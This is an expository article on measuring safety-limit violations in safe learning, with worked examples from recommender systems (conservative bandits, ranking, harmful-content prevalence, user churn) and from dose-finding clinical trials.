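# Measuring how far a safety limit was violated during learning, and what the measurement is worth when the harm is catastrophic or irreversible

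## What a safety function is and what a violation can reveal

In safe learning, a system finds out which actions work by trying them, but it must keep the harm they cause within a limit. Nobody knows in advance how much harm each action does, so the system has to learn that by trying them too.

A recommender system chooses which videos, posts or products each user sees next, and learns from clicks and viewing time which choices hold attention. Some of those choices may harm the user, by disrupting sleep or reinforcing a compulsion, and the operator wants to keep that harm below a limit. A dose-finding trial gives a new drug to small groups of patients at different, usually increasing, doses to find the dose that later trials should use. The limit is on toxicity, which investigators typically measure by the number of dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs), side effects severe enough, by the trial's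 definition, to count against raising the dose.

Such a system may eventually take an action that breaks its limit, and its designers or evaluators then face three questions. Can anyone observe how far the action exceeded the limit, or only that it did? Can an algorithm that assumes violations never happen use that observation? And what is the observation worth if the harm was catastrophic or irreversible?

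### Learning in rounds

Researchers usually divide the learning into rounds. In each round the learner chooses an action x, such as a dose, a ranking of videos or a setting on a machine. It then receives a reward, a number for how well the action served its purpose, and perhaps a safety observation. The reward and the safety observation can come from different instruments at different times. In *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018) searched for good settings of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries. They suggest that a clinical trial might use its first stage only to ask patients about comfort.

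The safety function, g, gives the quantity that must not exceed the limit, h, for each action x. An action is safe when g(x) ≤ h. A violation is an action taken with g(x) > h, and its extent is g(x) − h. If the limit is 100 units of some substance in the blood and a dose produces 130, the extent is 30. Some works score safety instead of harm, so the inequality is reversed. Changing the sign of both the function and the limit converts one form into the other. A system with several limits has several safety functions, and one action can violate some limits but not others.

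The learner does not know g. It usually has only observations at the actions it took. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) distinguishes full feedback, where the learner observes the constraint values of every available action after each round, from bandit feedback, where it observes only those of the action it chose. For example, a doctor who gives a patient 20 mg does not find out what 40 mg would have done to the same patient that day. The extent of a violation therefore describes only one action, and inferring anything about other actions from it requires a model.

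The usual model is a Gaussian process. On a graph of toxicity against dose, many curves could pass near a handful of measured points. A Gaussian process weighs them all, favouring curves of a kind the designer specified beforehand (typically smooth ones). At every dose it gives a mean, which is the best guess, and an uncertainty, which is small near tested doses and large far from them. The underlying assumption is that similar settings give similar results. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) states this assumption and reviews Bayesian optimization, a family of methods that use such a model to pick the next experiment when experiments are expensive. All but one of the 110 studies on real hardware that it reviewed used Gaussian processes.

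The learner uses the model to work out its safe set, the actions it currently certifies as safe. The rule that Sui and colleagues use also needs a known cap on how fast the safety function can change from one action to the next. The learner starts with the top of the model's uncertainty band at an action already in the safe set, then adds the most that the function could rise between that action and a neighbouring one. If the total is within the limit, the neighbour joins the safe set. For example, if the limit is 1.0, the top of the band at 10 mg is 0.7, and toxicity cannot rise by more than 0.1 per milligram, then every dose up to 13 mg is certified. The learner can test 13 mg, narrow the band there, and perhaps certify slightly higher doses. But if unsafe doses lie between the starting dose and the best one, no sequence of certified steps can reach the best dose.

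*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) assumes that the learner starts with one action that meets the limit and then receives noisy observations of both reward and safety. In *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, Sridharan and Yoo (2024) argue that a learner allowed no violations cannot learn at all without an initial set of safe actions, and that even such a set may not be enough. In their example, harm grows in proportion to the action at an unknown rate, and zero is the only action known to be safe. Every candidate rate predicts the same harm at zero, so the learner gains no information about the rate by playing zero and never has grounds to play anything else.

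A zero dose is this kind of safe but uninformative starting point. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) avoids this problem by assuming known upper bounds on the toxicity and on the noise, which together imply that some small positive dose is safe before any data arrive. Somebody still has to supply prior knowledge, but in the form of these bounds instead of a list of safe actions.

### The true value and the reading

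A numeric reading is the true safety value plus noise, y = g(x) + e. By the usual convention, stated in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), the limit applies to g(x), but the learner receives only y. A reading above the limit is therefore not necessarily a violation.

Measurement noise can make a safe dose appear to violate the limit. Suppose the limit is 1.0, the true value at some dose is 0.9, and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. The dose is safe, but about 31% of readings will be above 1.0. Over twenty rounds at this dose, the operator should expect about six apparent violations. Those high readings average about 1.13, so the logged violations would average about 0.13 even though the true value is 0.1 below the limit. Noise can also hide a real violation. If the true value is 1.1, about 31% of readings will fall below the limit.

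A model helps because it combines each reading with the others. If earlier data put the true value at 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a new reading comes in at 1.2, weighting each by its precision moves the best estimate to 0.96. This is still inside the limit, but the probability of a violation rises from about 16% to about 33%. That result justifies caution at this dose but is a poor basis for recording an extent of 0.2.

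In Dragazis and Pacchiano's dosing model, the noise term covers both measurement error and physiological factors that the model leaves out, and the two mean very different things for the patient. If a reading was high because the assay misread the blood sample, the patient was not harmed. If the assay was right and the patient clears the drug slowly, the dose may be acceptable on average, but it still harmed this patient. Repeating the assay on the same sample would help tell the two cases apart, but collecting more data with one reading per patient would not.

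Their remedy requires the cost realized in each round to stay within the limit with probability at least 1 − δ, for a δ that the user picks. Most earlier work of this type limits the expected cost instead. At full dose, this requirement is met if the average toxicity plus κ√(2 ln(1/δ)) stays within the limit h, where κ bounds the spread of the noise. For δ = 0.05, the added margin is about 2.45κ. With a limit of 1.0 and κ = 0.2, the average toxicity must be at most about 0.51, whereas an expected-cost limit would allow anything up to 1.0. Part of that gap arises because the condition has to hold without knowing the shape of the noise. If the noise were normal with a standard deviation of 0.2, an average of 0.67 would be low enough. In their model, the spread also shrinks as the dose falls, so a lower dose reduces both the average toxicity and the margin needed.

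Papers on safe Bayesian optimization differ on which quantity the limit applies to. Stenger and colleagues apply it to the noisy realization, whereas *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* applies it to the true function. A violation, as defined above, always concerns the true value. Where the noise is real variation between patients or users, the true value is an average over people, so a person can be harmed without a violation. A designer who wants to protect individuals has to define the limit differently from the start.

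### Finding out what can be observed

Engineers who optimize designs by computer simulation have long had to deal with limits that they can only test by running something. Le Digabel and Wild (2015), in *A Taxonomy of Constraints in Simulation-Based Optimization*, sorted such limits with four distinctions, and their scheme carries over well to learning systems if "running the simulation" becomes "taking the action". As questions to put to the people who run a system, the distinctions come to this:

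- Can anyone check the limit without acting? A maximum licensed dose or an age rating needs no experiment. The safety functions that matter for learning fail this test, since only an action produces evidence about them.
- Is the limit part of the stated problem, so that a breach would show up as a breach of that limit? If not, Le Digabel and Wild call the constraint hidden.
- Does an observation give an amount, or only a flag? And on which side of the limit does the amount exist?
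- After a violation, do the other outputs still mean anything? If they do, the constraint is relaxable.

Le Digabel and Wild stress that a constraint's class depends on what the problem's designer passes on, so the same bound can be a formula in one description and the output of an opaque program in another. The same is true of safety data. For example, a laboratory measures a concentration, compares it with a threshold, and sends the algorithm only "high" or "normal", discarding the extent of the violation. Before concluding that a system yields only yes-or-no reports, it is worth checking whether a number exists at an earlier step.

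The scheme is useful mainly for its question about amounts, because "quantifiable" covers three situations. In the simplest, the distance from the limit can be measured on both the safe and unsafe sides. The online supplement to Le Digabel and Wild's *A Taxonomy of Constraints in Black-Box Simulation-Based Optimization* gives the example of a simulated chemical plant whose styrene must reach a purity of 0.99. Designs tried during the optimization may fall short, and the shortfall is a natural measure of the violation. A learner can then fit one curve through all its readings, safe and unsafe.

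Sometimes the value of a safety function can be measured only while the system is safe. The example in the 2015 paper is a program that has to finish within 10 seconds, on a machine that interrupts it at 10 seconds. A run of 9.4 seconds shows exactly how close it came to the limit, but a run that would have taken 11 seconds leaves the same record as one that would have taken an hour. The operator could measure larger violations by moving the interruption to 20 seconds, which would add at most ten seconds of computing to a run. When the quantity is toxicity, measuring larger violations means letting the harm continue. The missing measurements are less of a problem than they look for an algorithm designed never to violate the limit, because it uses only measurements from the safe side.

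Other safety functions do the reverse and give an amount only when the limit has been violated. Suppose a simulation should run to time T. If it stops early at time t, the gap T − t measures how badly it failed. All runs that finish get the same reading, whether the design finished comfortably or nearly stopped, so a learner moving towards the limit gets no warning until its first violation.

For some limits, the learner gets only a yes-or-no report. Le Digabel and Wild describe a simulator that raises a flag if toxicity reached a given level at some point in the run, without recording when or how high. They conclude that such a flag should be modeled with a classifier that separates safe actions from unsafe ones, rather than with the curve through values that suits a measured amount. If the flag is exact, repeating an action reveals nothing more about how far it exceeds the limit. Sridharan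 and Yoo allow for random reports, in which the probability of a "yes" depends on the underlying safety value, so the frequency of "yes" over many rounds carries information about how far over the limit the action is. They also consider systems with several limits where the report names only one, and the most violated limit is the most likely to be named. How much a learner loses by getting such reports instead of numbers depends on the model.

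The last kind is the hidden constraint, where the simulation fails and returns either nothing or an undocumented error code. When Le Digabel and Wild's supplement draws designs evenly from a specified range in the styrene example, 60% of the runs end early for reasons unrelated to any of the simulator's four documented failure flags. *Towards a Systematic Development Process of Optimization Methods* (2016) calls this the worst kind of constraint because it amounts to dealing with faulty software. The original taxonomy is less severe, rightly, since the software may be working correctly. A program that takes the logarithm of its input should fail when the input is zero or negative, and the constraint is hidden only because nobody gave the optimizer the rule that inputs must be positive. The taxonomy also notes that a hidden violation may go unnoticed altogether, which is more troubling for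 a learning system. A recommender that harms users in a way its operator never thought to define has a constraint of this sort.

| What the learner can observe | Everyday example | What remains after a violation |
|---|---|---|
| An amount on both sides of the limit | A speedometer on a road with a 50 km/h limit | The speed, and so the excess |
| An amount only while safe | A luggage scale that shows kilograms up to a 23 kg allowance and "over" beyond it | The fact that the bag weighs more than 23 kg |
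| An amount only when violated | A library fine of so much per day overdue | The number of days; a punctual return leaves no sign of how early it was |
| Yes or no | A smoke alarm | The fact that smoke passed the trigger level |
| Hidden | A laptop that switches off without a message | The fact that something went wrong |

### Whether the rest of the data survives

Le Digabel and Wild define a constraint as relaxable if the simulation still gives meaningful outputs when the constraint is violated. A budget limit is relaxable in this sense because the simulation can still compute the strength and weight of a design that exceeds it. In their contrasting example, a simulation stops when a concentration drops below zero and returns "not a number" for every output except the concentration, which still shows the extent of the violation. The simulated toxicity flag does the opposite, leaving all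 other outputs intact but not showing the extent of the violation. A designer therefore needs to know both whether a constraint is relaxable and whether the extent of its violation can be measured.

In a cancer trial, a patient who has a bad but survivable side effect may still provide a valid measurement of whether the tumour shrank, but if the patient dies or withdraws, that measurement is never made. Similarly, a recommender still receives clicks from a user after a bad evening, unless the user deletes the app. Control engineers also lose the measurement when a machine has to shut down in the middle of an experiment. Stenger and colleagues describe the resulting data as a success flag plus a performance figure that exists only if the flag is positive. Special crash models exist for such data.

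Whether a constraint is relaxable has no bearing on whether violating it is acceptable. Le Digabel and Wild wrote for people whose experiments are computer runs, where breaking a relaxable constraint wastes some computing time, so they can advise that relaxable constraints need to hold only at the final solution. A dose limit is relaxable by the definition if exceeding it leaves every other measurement intact, but the overdose can still harm the patient.

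### Faults that the classification leaves out

A safety function can pass every question above and still yield poor evidence, for reasons to do with how people collect it.

One problem is delay. The round-based setup assumes that each observation arrives before the next choice. If a trial enrols three patients a week and a side effect takes six weeks to appear, eighteen more patients can receive the same dose before the first reading arrives, however exact that reading is.

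Scales also have a maximum. On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 10 with the limit at 7, no recorded violation can exceed 3, and a 10 covers everything at least as bad as the worst case the scale's designers imagined. The scale therefore measures severity below the limit but only a short way above it. If someone fits a model to the 10s as though they were true values, it will show harm levelling off where harm may still be rising.

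A proxy is a quantity measured in place of the harm, such as liver enzymes in the blood for liver injury or user complaints for distress. A measurement of how far the proxy exceeded the limit may be very precise, but it can be used to estimate the extent of harm only if someone has established how the proxy relates to the harm. That relation must also hold above the limit, where data are scarcest because people try to stay below it.

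The hardest fault to repair is harm that no one can trace to a single action. If someone watches two hundred videos in a month and sleeps worse by the end of it, that observation doesn't give a value of g for any one video. A designer can restore a proper safety function by redefining the action as a month's policy for choosing videos, but each user then supplies twelve rounds a year instead of thousands. A milder version of the problem appears in the simulation literature. Le Digabel and Wild point out that when there are several hidden constraints, a crash does not show which one failed.

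### Catastrophic and irreversible harm

The extent of a violation is how far it goes past the limit, measured on the scale of the safety function. That scale does not measure two properties of harm, which writers on safety often treat as one.

Irreversible harm is harm that no later action can undo, and it is always irreversible for a particular party. A faint scar from a needle is irreversible for the patient but almost trivial. When a user closes an account in irritation and never returns, the loss is irreversible for the learning system, which gets no more observations from that person, but the user may be better off.

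Catastrophic harm is harm so large that later good results cannot make up for it. It can still be reversible. Suppose an algorithm tunes the temperature of a chemical reactor to save fuel, and overheats it while no one is inside the plant. The owner rebuilds the plant in two years and it runs as before, but rebuilding costs more than all the fuel the algorithm could have saved in the plant's lifetime. A patient's death from a trial drug is both catastrophic and irreversible.

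Whether a harm counts as catastrophic depends partly on how long the system will run. If each round can earn a reward of at most 1 and a thousand rounds remain, later rewards can't make up for a harm above 1,000 in the same units. With a million rounds remaining, the threshold is 1,000,000. This calculation assumes that harm and reward can be measured in the same unit. Many people would reject that assumption when the harm is a death, and would call the death catastrophic however many rounds remain.

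The standard set-up has trouble expressing either property. In the bandit setting, as Sui and colleagues note, decisions do not change the state of the world, so the learner faces the same choices next round whatever it did in this one. Such a model cannot represent irreversibility. Models with states can, and work on safe exploration in them commonly restricts the learner to behaviour that lets it recover, with high probability, from any state it reaches. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) observes that formal models of safe exploration with constraints capture irreparable errors when they require zero or nearly zero violation. A model that allows the total of violations to grow slowly treats each one as harm that the learner can absorb.

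A different difficulty is that the size of a violation may be bounded by assumption. Sridharan and Yoo and *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* both assume safety values between −1 and 1, so no violation can be larger than 1. Mathematically, this is a harmless choice of units, provided that the harm is bounded. According to *Learning When Not to Learn*, methods that learn a constraint using a safe fallback action generally need both a bound on the violation in any one step and a fallback that clears the limit by a known margin to obtain zero violation.

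## Measuring the severity of a violation in a recommender system

The operator of a recommender system can choose among several safety functions. The limit might apply to a fall in clicks, the order of a list, the share of views that go to harmful content, or the number of users who leave. The choice affects what the operator can learn from a violation. The easiest functions to measure mostly describe the operator's losses, while harm to users is harder to measure.

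### Performance below a baseline

One option is to compare the system with whatever it would replace. In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) describe a fictional company that wants to try new content on its landing page and use a bandit algorithm to find what earns the most, but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. They require that after every round the total reward so far is at least 1 − α times what the default page would have earned, with α set to 0.1 for this company.

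Suppose 5.0% of visitors click on the default page, so the floor is 4.5%. The safety function is the shortfall, g(x) = 5.0% minus the click rate of page x, and the limit h is 0.5 percentage points. A new page with a click rate of 4.2% has a shortfall of 0.8 points, which exceeds a per-page limit by 0.3 points. Over 100,000 visitors, it gets about 4,200 clicks, about 300 fewer than a page at the floor would get.

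The operator has to estimate the 4.2% click rate, which is easy with heavy traffic. With 100,000 visitors, the standard error is about 0.06 percentage points, which puts the extent of the violation between roughly 0.2 and 0.4 points. With 1,000 visitors, the standard error is 0.63 points, and the operator could not tell this page from one that beats the default. Unlike a dose-finding trial, a large website gets its 100,000 visitors quickly, loses one click per failure, and records clicks within seconds.

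This calculation treats the baseline as known. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes this assumption as reasonable because a company usually has plenty of data from its current strategy. The paper also extends its method to an unknown baseline. If the operator in the example had to estimate the default page's click rate from another 100,000 visitors, the range for the extent would widen to about 0.13 to 0.47 points.

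Wu and colleagues' limit applies to the running total, though, so it can be met even when some rounds go badly. Their "budget" is the amount by which total reward exceeds the floor. In the example, each visitor who gets the default page adds 0.005 clicks to the budget on average, and each visitor who gets the 4.2% page removes 0.003. After 400,000 visitors to the default page, the budget is 2,000 clicks. That allows about 667,000 visits to the 4.2% page, or about 44,000 visits to a page that nobody clicks. The limit is sensible for a company worried about cash, but it protects users poorly because the good experiences of the first 400,000 visitors offset the bad experiences of the next 44,000.

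An algorithm that works this way has to keep a running estimate of its distance from the limit. Wu and colleagues' Conservative UCB first picks the action that looks best on an optimistic estimate, then makes a pessimistic estimate of the budget after that action. If the pessimistic estimate is at least zero, it takes the action. Otherwise it takes the default action, which builds the budget up again. Kazerouni and colleagues do much the same where rewards depend on features of the user and the item. Their algorithm takes the optimistic action only if the limit would hold under every parameter value consistent with the data. They prove a bound on the number of rounds spent on the default that does not grow with the length of the run.

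*Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Khezeli and Bitar, 2020) instead requires the expected reward in each round to stay above a fixed threshold, with high probability. With a threshold of 4.5%, the 4.2% page is never acceptable, whatever the system earned before. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) also sets a limit for each round, as a fraction of the baseline's reward.

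*Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) recommends this kind of limit for recommender systems, arguing that no round would then severely dissatisfy a user. The limit can't guarantee that, because it still applies to an expected reward. Suppose everyone rates the baseline item 4.0 out of 5, while 90% of users rate a new item 4.5 and the other 10% rate it 0. The new item passes because its average is 4.05, even though it severely dissatisfies one user in ten.

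Two variants change what the operator can measure. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the rewards the learner actually received, and assumes that the default action gives a known, constant reward. The operator can then calculate the size of a violation by subtraction, without a statistical estimate. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) replaces the percentage with an allowance that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. Multiplying the number of rounds by ten adds a fixed amount to the permitted loss, whereas a 10% allowance would grow tenfold.

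### Badly ordered lists

A recommender usually shows a list, and users suffer if poor items sit at the top. Li, Kveton and colleagues (2018) defined a safety limit for this case in *BubbleRank*. Their algorithm starts from the existing ranker's list. At each step, it randomly swaps pairs of neighbouring items if it does not yet know which is more attractive. A click on only one item of a pair counts as evidence for that item. Once the evidence is strong enough, the better item takes the higher place permanently. No item appears more than one place away from its position in the current best list.

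A pair of items is wrongly ordered if the less attractive item is above the more attractive one. Li and colleagues count a violation whenever a displayed list of K items has over K/2 more wrongly ordered pairs than the initial list. For a list of ten items, the allowance is five, so if the initial list has 10 wrongly ordered pairs, the limit is 15. A randomly shuffled list of ten items has an average of 22.5 wrongly ordered pairs out of 45, which is 7.5 above the limit.

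Li and colleagues tested BubbleRank on 100 frequent queries from a public log of the Yandex search engine. They used the log to fit three models of how people click. In the cascade model, the user reads from the top, clicks on the first attractive item and stops. In the dependent click model, the user may carry on after a click. In the position-based model, the chance that a user looks at an item depends only on its position. They simulated users with each model and compared BubbleRank with three algorithms that had no safety limit. The table gives the average number of violations in the first 100 steps.

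| Algorithm | Cascade model | Dependent click model | Position-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CascadeKL-UCB | 24.1 | 23.3 | 23.6 |
| BatchRank | 83.0 | 71.9 | 59.6 |
| TopRank | 83.6 | 71.5 | 57.0 |

BubbleRank never violated the limit in the experiments, which ran for 5 million steps. BatchRank and TopRank did badly at the start because they shuffle lists at random to cancel out the effect of position. BubbleRank lost fewer clicks early on, but BatchRank and TopRank learned the best order faster in the long run. CascadeKL-UCB, designed for the cascade model, kept violating the limit at a steady rate under the position-based model.

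These figures show how many steps violated the limit, but not by how much. A list with six extra wrong pairs adds one to the count, and so does a list with thirty. Li and colleagues could have computed the extent of each violation, since their simulator contained the true attractiveness of every item. An operator with real users doesn't know the true order, because the system is still trying to learn it. The operator can only estimate the number of wrong pairs from clicks, and the estimate is least accurate at the start, when most of the violations happen.

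The number of wrong pairs is also a crude measure of severity. It rises by one whether an item that attracts 30% of users is placed below one that attracts 29% or below one that attracts 1%. Weighting each pair by the gap in attractiveness would bring the measure closer to what users lose.

In his thesis *Optimizing Ranking Systems Online as Bandits* (2021), Li wrote that BubbleRank was, to his knowledge, the first safe online re-ranking algorithm. Gupta, Oosterhuis and de Rijke later studied safety in counterfactual learning to rank, which learns a new ranking from users' clicks on an old one. Their 2023 and 2024 papers became chapters of the thesis *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025). Learning from logged clicks moves much of the risk out of the learning phase, but a poor ranking can still reach users when the operator deploys it.

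### Exposure to harmful content

Clicks and list order are poor measures of whether content harms the people who see it. The large platforms publish figures on harmful content. YouTube publishes the violative view rate, an estimate of the percentage of views that go to videos that break its rules, excluding spam. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, YouTube samples views and sends the videos to reviewers, who decide whether each one breaks the rules. Because YouTube samples views, a video that a million people watched counts for far more than one that ten people watched. The estimate fell from 0.63–0.72% in the last quarter of 2017 to 0.08–0.09% in the last quarter of 2024.

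Meta's equivalent is prevalence. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) explain that the company estimates it by labelling samples of content for violations. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) for the first half of the year shows that the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026. On Instagram it rose from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15%. Meta attributes both increases to real-world events.

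Neither company's published figures weight violations by severity. YouTube's reviewers decide only whether a video violates policy, and every violative view counts the same. Meta reports separate figures for each policy area, which distinguishes kinds of harm but not how bad the harm was within an area. Both rates combine many yes-or-no judgments into an amount, so an operator can measure how far prevalence exceeded a limit. If the limit is 0.10% and the estimate is 0.15%, the violation is 0.05 percentage points. This measures how much too often users saw harmful content, but not how harmful the content was.

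Two systems can therefore have the same prevalence and do very different amounts of harm. Suppose each serves a million views, and 1,000 of them are views of content that breaks the rules. Reviewers grade each of those 1,000 views as mild (1 unit of harm), serious (10 units) or extreme (100 units).

| | Mild views | Serious views | Extreme views | Prevalence | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
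| System A | 990 | 10 | 0 | 0.10% | 1,090 |
| System B | 900 | 50 | 50 | 0.10% | 6,400 |

System B does almost six times as much harm. If the limit is 2,000 units per million views, system A is within the limit and system B exceeds it by 4,400. However, these results depend heavily on the weights. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the totals would be 1,010 and 1,150, and the systems would look almost equally harmful. Somebody has to decide how many mild violations are as bad as an extreme one, because traffic data can't determine that. Prevalence also doesn't measure how violating views are distributed among users. A thousand of them could reach a thousand users once each, or twenty users fifty times each.

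Grading severity takes larger samples too. At a violative view rate of 0.09%, a random sample of 10,000 views contains about nine violations. If one violation in a hundred is extreme, reviewers would need to look at about 1.1 million views to expect ten extreme ones, so the worst content is the hardest to measure even on a platform with billions of views. An operator can get a better estimate by oversampling content that software flags as dangerous and correcting for the oversampling, but this helps only with harms the software can recognize.

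The readings can also change when users' exposure has not. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% because the company had changed how it trained reviewers and organized their work. Google's list of changes to its reporting, *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, records that stricter rules on gambling content slightly raised the violative view rate in early 2025, since some videos that had been allowed now counted as violations.

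In March 2026, Meta also announced that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools in measuring prevalence. In the report that followed, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributes the drop to large language models that closed gaps in enforcement. That may well be right, but a new measuring method can shift a figure by this much on its own, as the Instagram case showed. Relabelling an old sample with the new method would separate the two effects.

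The measurement also depends on who decides what counts as a violation. When YouTube introduced its rate in 2021, the NZ Herald pointed out that it relied on YouTube's own rulings, with no independent audit. If reviewers became more lenient, the rate could fall while users kept seeing the same videos.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to publish regular transparency reports, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) cites this as a reason for moving the company's reports to a half-yearly schedule. Article 34 also requires these platforms to assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, considering both severity and probability. Such an assessment covers a whole service, so it doesn't give a learning algorithm a value of g for a particular recommendation, or even for a particular version of the recommender. To measure g for each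 version, the operator would have to assign users to versions at random and sample each version's views separately.

### Users who leave

*Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) presents a bandit model in which the system loses data when users leave. Users arrive one at a time, and each belongs to a type that the system cannot see. The system recommends articles from different categories. A user who clicks stays for another recommendation, but a user who does not click may leave for good, with a probability that depends on the user's type and the category. The system's recommendations therefore affect how much data it can collect.

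Keinan and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences*, study a simpler version in which any dislike ends the session. A dislike is informative about the user's type, but the system learns it too late to help that user. In their example, half of all users are of type 1 and half of type 2:

| Chance that a user likes the recommendation | Type 1 | Type 2 |
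|---|---|---|
| Category 1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Category 2 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Always recommending category 2 earns about 4.0 likes per user on average. Always recommending category 1 earns about 9.6, and Keinan and Ben-Porat show that this is the best policy for their objective, the average number of likes. But it does worse for type 2 users, 90% of whom leave after the first recommendation. They give about 0.1 likes each on average, compared with 4.3 when category 2 is always recommended. Type 1 users give 19 likes each on average under the best policy.

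The departures also distort later measurements of satisfaction. Suppose 10,000 users arrive and the system always recommends category 1. In the first round, 52.5% of users like the recommendation. Among those who remain, the figure rises to 87% in the second round and 94% in the third. It rises because users who disliked the recommendations have left, not because anyone's taste has changed or the recommendations have improved. An operator who measured satisfaction only among active users would see steady improvement while the system drove away nearly half its audience.

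The solution is to count every user who arrived, including those who later left. Of the original 10,000 users, 5,250 liked the first recommendation, about 4,560 also liked the second, and about 4,290 liked all three. Departure can also serve as the safety function. If the limit is that at most 1% of users leave after a given kind of recommendation, and 3% do, the violation is 2 percentage points. With enough users, the operator can measure this well. Ben-Porat and colleagues' algorithm learns from one user to the next in this way. With a single type of user, or with two types and two categories, its total loss compared with the best policy grows only roughly with the square root of the number of users.

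Departures are harder to detect in practice than in these models, where the system knows at once that a user has left. Few people announce that they are leaving. Someone who has not opened an app for ten days may have quit or may be on holiday, and the operator has to wait to find out. Waiting longer makes the count of departures more accurate but delays the feedback.

A departure is also a poor measure of how badly the system treated that person, because a user who was slightly bored and one who was deeply distressed leave the same record. The operator can quantify its own loss, since a type 1 user who leaves in the example would have given another 19 likes on average, but it has no such figure for the user's loss.

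Both models measure a user's benefit by the number of likes or clicks, so they count a user who keeps clicking as well served. For the harms that matter most here, more clicks can mean more harm. Somebody who watches videos until three in the morning and regrets it every day produces more clicks than somebody who goes to bed, so a limit on lost clicks would never register a violation. If the harm lasts, such as months of poor sleep, the logs may show only that the user kept coming back.

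To measure this kind of harm, the operator needs information from outside the logs. It could randomly assign users to two versions of the recommender and, some months later, ask 2,000 people from each group how they sleep. If 20% report poor sleep with the old version and 23% with the new one, the difference is 3 points, with a margin of error of about 2.5 points. This method is slow and imprecise. The survey also has to include people who have stopped using the service, and it covers only those who answer. If the users harmed most are the least likely to reply, the true difference is larger than the measured one.

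## Measuring the severity of a violation in a clinical trial

A phase I trial is usually the first test of a new drug in people. In a dose-finding phase I trial, investigators start at or near the lowest of a few doses, often with three patients in a group. They follow each group for a set period, typically 21 to 28 days in cancer trials, and then raise, repeat or lower the dose for the next group. They are looking for the maximum tolerated dose, the highest dose at which the probability of a dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) stays close to or below a permitted rate, commonly between 0.20 and 0.30.

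Investigators examine every patient, so they know far more about individual harm than a recommender's operator does. In cancer trials they grade side effects on a standard scale, the Common Terminology Criteria for Adverse Events (CTCAE), which the US National Cancer Institute publishes. *PoD-BIN* (Liu, Ji and Lin, 2021) lists its general grades as mild (1), moderate (2), severe (3), life-threatening or disabling (4) and death (5). Each trial's protocol specifies which events count as dose-limiting toxicities (DLTs), usually those of grade 3 or higher. Most protocols count blood toxicities only from grade 4, according to *Dose-finding designs using a novel quasi-continuous endpoint for multiple toxicities* (Ezzalfani, Zohar and colleagues, 2013).

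### Harm to a patient and toxicity of a dose

In such a trial, "severity" can mean how badly one patient was hurt, which the grade records, or how far a dose's true DLT probability exceeds the permitted rate. When the limit applies to DLTs, the safety function g(x) is the probability that a patient at dose x has one, and h is the permitted rate. If half of all patients would have a DLT at some dose and the permitted rate is 0.30, the extent of the violation is 0.20.

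Nobody can observe that 0.20 in a single patient, because a patient either has a DLT or does not. A limit of 0.30 allows up to three patients in ten to have one, so a DLT, even a fatal one, is not in itself a violation. A patient who feels fine may still have received a dose whose DLT probability is far above the limit.

Suppose six patients receive a dose and three have DLTs. If the investigators start from a uniform prior, which treats every DLT probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, the result is a Beta(4,4) distribution, whose parameters are one plus the number of patients with a DLT and one plus the number without. Its mean is 0.50, which is 0.20 above the limit of 0.30, so the best estimate of the extent is 0.20. But the 95% interval for the DLT probability runs from about 0.18 to 0.82, so the extent could be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.52. The dose could be well within the limit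 or could cause DLTs in about four patients in five. The probability that it exceeds the limit is about 0.87.

More patients would narrow the interval. With 30 DLTs in 60 patients, it would be about 0.38 to 0.62, but no responsible investigator would give 54 more people a dose that already looked too toxic. Chance also has a large effect in small groups. A dose with a DLT probability of exactly 0.30 produces three or more DLTs in six patients about 26% of the time.

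Investigators can act without knowing how far a dose exceeds the limit. Liu and colleagues use a common safety rule that removes a dose, and all higher ones, once at least three patients have received it and the probability that it exceeds the limit is above 0.95. They calculate that probability from the same uniform prior. With a limit of 0.30, the rule would remove a dose after four DLTs in six patients (probability 0.97) or three in three (0.99), but not after two in three (0.92) or three in six. After three in six, the ordinary rules would probably still lower the dose for the next group.

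A dose's average probability of dose-limiting toxicity (DLT) can hide a group that fares badly. If the probability is 0.20 for men and 0.40 for women, and a trial enrols equal numbers of each, the average is 0.30, so the dose meets a limit of 0.30 even though women exceed it. *Safe Exploration in Dose Finding Clinical Trials with Heterogeneous Participants* (Chien, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2024) models toxicity separately for subgroups that investigators define in advance, while letting data from one subgroup inform the estimates for another. This can reveal violations that an average hides, but each estimate rests on even fewer patients, and most early trials enrol under 100 people in total.

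### What a DLT count leaves out

In each of two hypothetical trials, three of six patients have a DLT. In the first trial, all three have severe diarrhoea that clears up within days of stopping the drug. In the second, two have the same diarrhoea and the third dies. Both trials get the same Beta(4,4) distribution, because a death and a reversible grade 3 event each count as one DLT. The investigators have the grades in their case notes, so they could include more information about severity in the calculation than they do.

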